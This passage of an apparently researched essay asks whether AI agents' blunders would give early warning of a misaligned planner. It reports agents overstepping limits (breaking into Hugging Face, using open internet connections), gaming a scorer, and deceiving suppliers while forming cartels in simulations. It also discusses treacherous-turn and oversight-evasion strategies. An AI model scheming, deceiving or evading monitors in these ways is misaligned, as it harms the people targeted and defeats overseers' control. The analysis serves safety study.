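### Why a planner might avoid them

Some of the assistants' worst decisions came from trust and eagerness to please. A planner that cared only about its own aims would have no reason to sell everything for $1 because customers asked. Excluding such cases still leaves plenty of blunders to generalise from. Nobody pressed Mona to buy eggs, for example, and the agent that destroyed Grigorev's course platform had just loaded the file that listed it. A misaligned AI could also still have habits from training, such as a tendency to believe whatever it had last read.

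A misaligned planner could check its assumptions more carefully than these assistants did. A few minutes of checking would have prevented most of the database deletions, and an AI with one chance to carry out a plan would have more reason to check than an agent doing a routine chore. But an agent has to suspect an assumption before it can check it. The PocketOS agent acted on a guess about what a storage volume held without testing it. Some checks also leave traces, so an agent that keeps looking up who monitors it may attract attention.

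A misaligned planner could also wait until it knew enough. titotal replies that owners replace their models and that rival AIs may act first. The pace of releases supports the first point, since Anthropic released eight of the models in the Vending-Bench 2 table between February and November 2026. A model that waited a year might no longer be running. Alternatively, the planner could act only in areas it understood well, such as software, where it can test an idea and see the result at once. This would avoid many blunders for a while, but a plan to take power would probably have to involve people and institutions that no agent had dealt with before.

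The most serious objection is that the AI that people worry about would be far more capable than a shopkeeper. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI with bad aims would cooperate while it was weak, because people could still shut it down, and strike once it was strong enough to win. He calls this the treacherous turn. Before it happens, he suggests, people might see early AIs cause accidents through poor judgement and smarter ones cause fewer, and wrongly conclude that smarter AIs are safer. On this account, blunders would have declined since 2025 in much the same way whether AI was becoming safer or heading for disaster.

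Bostrom imagines an AI that deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way so that engineers will trust its successor more. Nothing suggests that the blunders described here were staged, but the possibility means a visible failure is not always a sign of ignorance.

An AI planning a treacherous turn must judge, without a trial, when it is strong enough to succeed, and titotal expects the first schemer to get this wrong. The AI must also start hiding its aims before it has had any practice, so it could reveal them by mistake. Goertzel's argument predicts this "sordid stumble", at least if AI improves in small steps.

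Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) makes a different argument, about what he calls the "first critical try". He accepts that people can learn from mistakes with weak systems. But a mistake with the first AI capable of killing everyone would leave nobody to learn from it, and he expects many of the important problems to appear only at that level of capability. Lessons from an AI shopkeeper's mistakes might then be of little use.

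This is a good reason not to count on blunders as practice, but a weaker reason to dismiss them as warnings, because a government could slow AI development after an alarming failure without knowing how to fix the cause. A more capable AI would also still have to find out local facts. It would be better at finding them, but nobody knows how much it would still not know.

### Evidence that both views predict

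Bayes' rule shows how much the blunders should change a person's mind. Let T be the view that a misaligned planner's early plans would fail visibly for lack of facts, and let B be the observation that assistants make situational blunders. Then

P(T | B) / P(¬T | B) = [P(T) / P(¬T)] × [P(B | T) / P(B | ¬T)]

The left side is the odds on T after seeing the blunders. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the blunders were under each of the two views.

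Suppose somebody is 40 per cent confident in T. If T is true, assistants are almost certain to blunder, say with 95 per cent probability. People who reject T also expect assistants to blunder, because assistants are trusting and less capable than the AI these people worry about. Say they would have put the chance at 90 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.06, so seeing assistants blunder raises confidence in T from 40 to 41 per cent.

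Collecting more blunders adds little evidence because the observations are not independent. Ten independent observations with the same ratio would raise confidence to 53 per cent. But once everybody knows that assistants blunder, both views predict the next blunder with near certainty, so observing it barely changes confidence in either view.

An agent that pursued a forbidden aim would be much better evidence. Suppose a missing fact has a 70 per cent chance of exposing such an attempt early if T is true, and a 20 per cent chance if T is false. Seeing an attempt exposed early would then raise confidence in T from 40 to 70 per cent, while learning afterwards that one had escaped early exposure would lower it from 40 to 20 per cent. People would have to allow for hearing about exposed attempts more often than hidden ones.

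All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on what the doubters would have predicted. Anyone who expected an AI that passes hard exams to run a café without trouble should have changed their mind a great deal.

### Lies and cartels in a simulated market

Some agents in Andon Labs' vending simulation have pursued profit dishonestly. According to Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Claude World, an unofficial site, describes how Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent price cut by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you". It had bought from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. In its review of the year, the model listed not paying refunds among its successful strategies.

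The table shows how the dishonest models did, along with Opus 4.8, which mostly stopped deceiving people.

| Model | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Lied to suppliers and about refunds, organised a cartel of all its competitors | $8,018 alone, against $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Deception and price-fixing | Best solo score at the time, $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Some price-fixing, no deception found | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in competitive runs |
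| Claude Fable 5 | Lied to a supplier, started every cartel in five competitive runs | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in those runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented rival quotes, broke 11 truces | About $7,000 in competitive runs, second to GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400 |

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 won the competition with $11,182, but TechFeed gives that figure as Opus 5's solo average. GPT-5.6 Sol actually won the competition. It broke two truces, and Kimi K3 broke one.

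The lies did not fail for lack of facts. An agent needs very little situational knowledge to claim that a rival has offered a lower price, as long as the supplier can't check, and far more to stock a café. Some misconduct may therefore be easier than honest work for an agent that lacks such knowledge, which weakens step 1 for small frauds, if not for large schemes. However, the simulation may have made lying too easy, since a real wholesaler could have checked its own records to see whether the customer bought 500 units a month.

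It is less clear that dishonesty made the models richer. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were dishonest and earned a lot, but Fable 5 was dishonest and came last of three, while GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel it was invited to join. Opus 4.8 deceived nobody, as far as Andon Labs could find, and earned less than Opus 4.7. But it also lost money by trusting fraudulent suppliers, so its honesty may not be why it earned less. If its honesty and gullibility had a common cause, a deceptive planner might be harder to fool than the assistants have been, but one model is too little evidence to tell.

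Competitive instructions put pressure on the agents to cheat, but they don't explain why models responded so differently. An unofficial guide, *Andon Labs*, quotes instructions to Mythos Preview that favoured "only the most profitable agents" after a year, and says that the instructions threatened the others with shutdown. In another set of simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The models also often knew that they were in a simulation, and may have behaved worse because no real person would suffer.

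Some of the models' reasoning resembled that of Bostrom's cooperative but untrustworthy AI. When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, it usually seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs could see this because it had the models' reasoning, which a supplier who received only the emails would not have had.

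### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is the closest anyone has come to watching AIs pursue a forbidden plan on a large scale. The agents' assigned task was to attack programs in a set of exercises called ExploitGym and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

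Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the intended way. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, found each other on an improvised message board. Within hours they worked out the correct flags without doing the tasks.

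The agents thought these flags were useless because they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had not used the intended method. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by handing in the flags. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer that didn't exist, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that they mainly hoped to learn how the scoring worked. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were after the solutions. METR's account of their motives is more convincing because METR could draw on the agents' reasoning.

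The agents' mistake was sensible, because their instructions said that they would fail if they used another method. One reader also pointed out, in the comments on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, that ExploitGym's published code penalises flags obtained in unintended ways. OpenAI's version lacked this check, which was purely situational knowledge. The agents could hardly ask about the check without revealing that they wanted to cheat, and a misaligned planner that had to keep its aims secret would face the same difficulty.

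The agents' false belief made their misconduct worse and much easier to notice, because it turned a small fraud inside a test into an attack on a real company, Hugging Face. Agents that knew the truth could have handed in stolen answers and left the company alone. This partly supports the optimist claim, since better-informed cheats might have escaped attention.

The agents made other mistakes that resembled those in the shops. One of the main organisers hoped that Hugging Face's computers might control the programs in the test, and lost interest after other agents found no connection. One agent invited objections to a risky step, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. Another accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an action nobody wanted. Breaking the rules did not make the agents less trusting or less eager to help. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least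 four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it, partly to help their "peers". A few refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

OpenAI had several chances to stop them. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using an earlier message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service that carried the board. OpenAI took the service offline after finding that agents had taken control of it, and resumed its security tests on 7 July. Agents had a new board by the next day.

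Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, 23 days after the June alert, when another alert had led its staff to stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys.

The evidence for step 4 is mixed. The agents were clumsy enough to set off alarms before the attack, and people noticed and investigated. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board until after the attack. OpenAI then responded strongly, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

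People disagree about whether there will be another such warning. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that this one "might be the last one we get". OpenAI blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) replies that impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between agents are all common. Its title also suggests that penalties for misbehaviour can favour agents that conceal it. If so, companies that penalise visible failures could make later ones harder to see.

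The agents wanted good marks rather than power, and they were also easier to catch than a planner bent on deceiving people would be. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, writes in a summary of the findings that they tried to hide their cheating from the scorer and only rarely from humans. They discussed it openly in reasoning that OpenAI had saved. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and found that it tended to adopt the agents' point of view, so the account may be too favorable to the agents.

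### When a false belief leads to misconduct

At Hugging Face, missing knowledge helped cause a bad plan, whereas the optimist claim treats it as something that hinders one. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 that can show whether this happens elsewhere. In each, an agent did, or tried to do, something its operators had not allowed.

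The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests include another case that clearly fits. Some of the agents that took unsanctioned action on the live internet were working from a faulty prompt, which had led them to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed. An agent that thinks every permitted route is closed has to either give up or break the rules, and these agents broke the rules.

Bouke lists this among six incidents in which the agent could not complete its task within the rules, though the institute's wording suggests that here it may have been able to. In the other five, the reports describe a real obstacle, such as a target that had expired after 24 hours, rather than a false belief that no solution existed. The classification is also shaky, because the first and second readings of the reports matched in only 55 per cent of cases on whether the task was possible.

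Agents seem to misbehave more often because they are stuck than because they are wrong. At Hugging Face, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates from this that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one: (0.93/198) / (0.07/700). Wang and colleagues found something similar when they rebuilt the first step of the incident. Listing a shared message board in the agents' settings was enough for some to start coordinating on it, but none of the 233 agents that already held a key opened it.

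The 22 incidents can't show how often ignorance stops a bad plan. In 20 of them the agent's action had a real effect outside its limits, and 19 involved an internet connection that should have been closed. An agent needs little knowledge of its surroundings to use a connection that was left open. Bouke also points out that a report written after a successful attempt rarely mentions the failed attempts before it, and the optimist claim is about those failed attempts.

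Some reports were also slow to come. In one case, involving an Australian government statistics portal, OpenAI did not detect the event of 18 June until 11 August, and disclosed it on 24 September.

In 13 of the incidents, the agent kept going when it could have stopped or asked for help. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to stop, but the command for doing so was broken, and it tried to give up seven more times. Google's Gemini broke into three real systems during security tests, but each time stopped once it recognised that the target was real. Recognising this was enough to stop Gemini because it was not trying to attack a real company. A misaligned planner that learned the same thing would not have that reason to stop, and would know more about its target.
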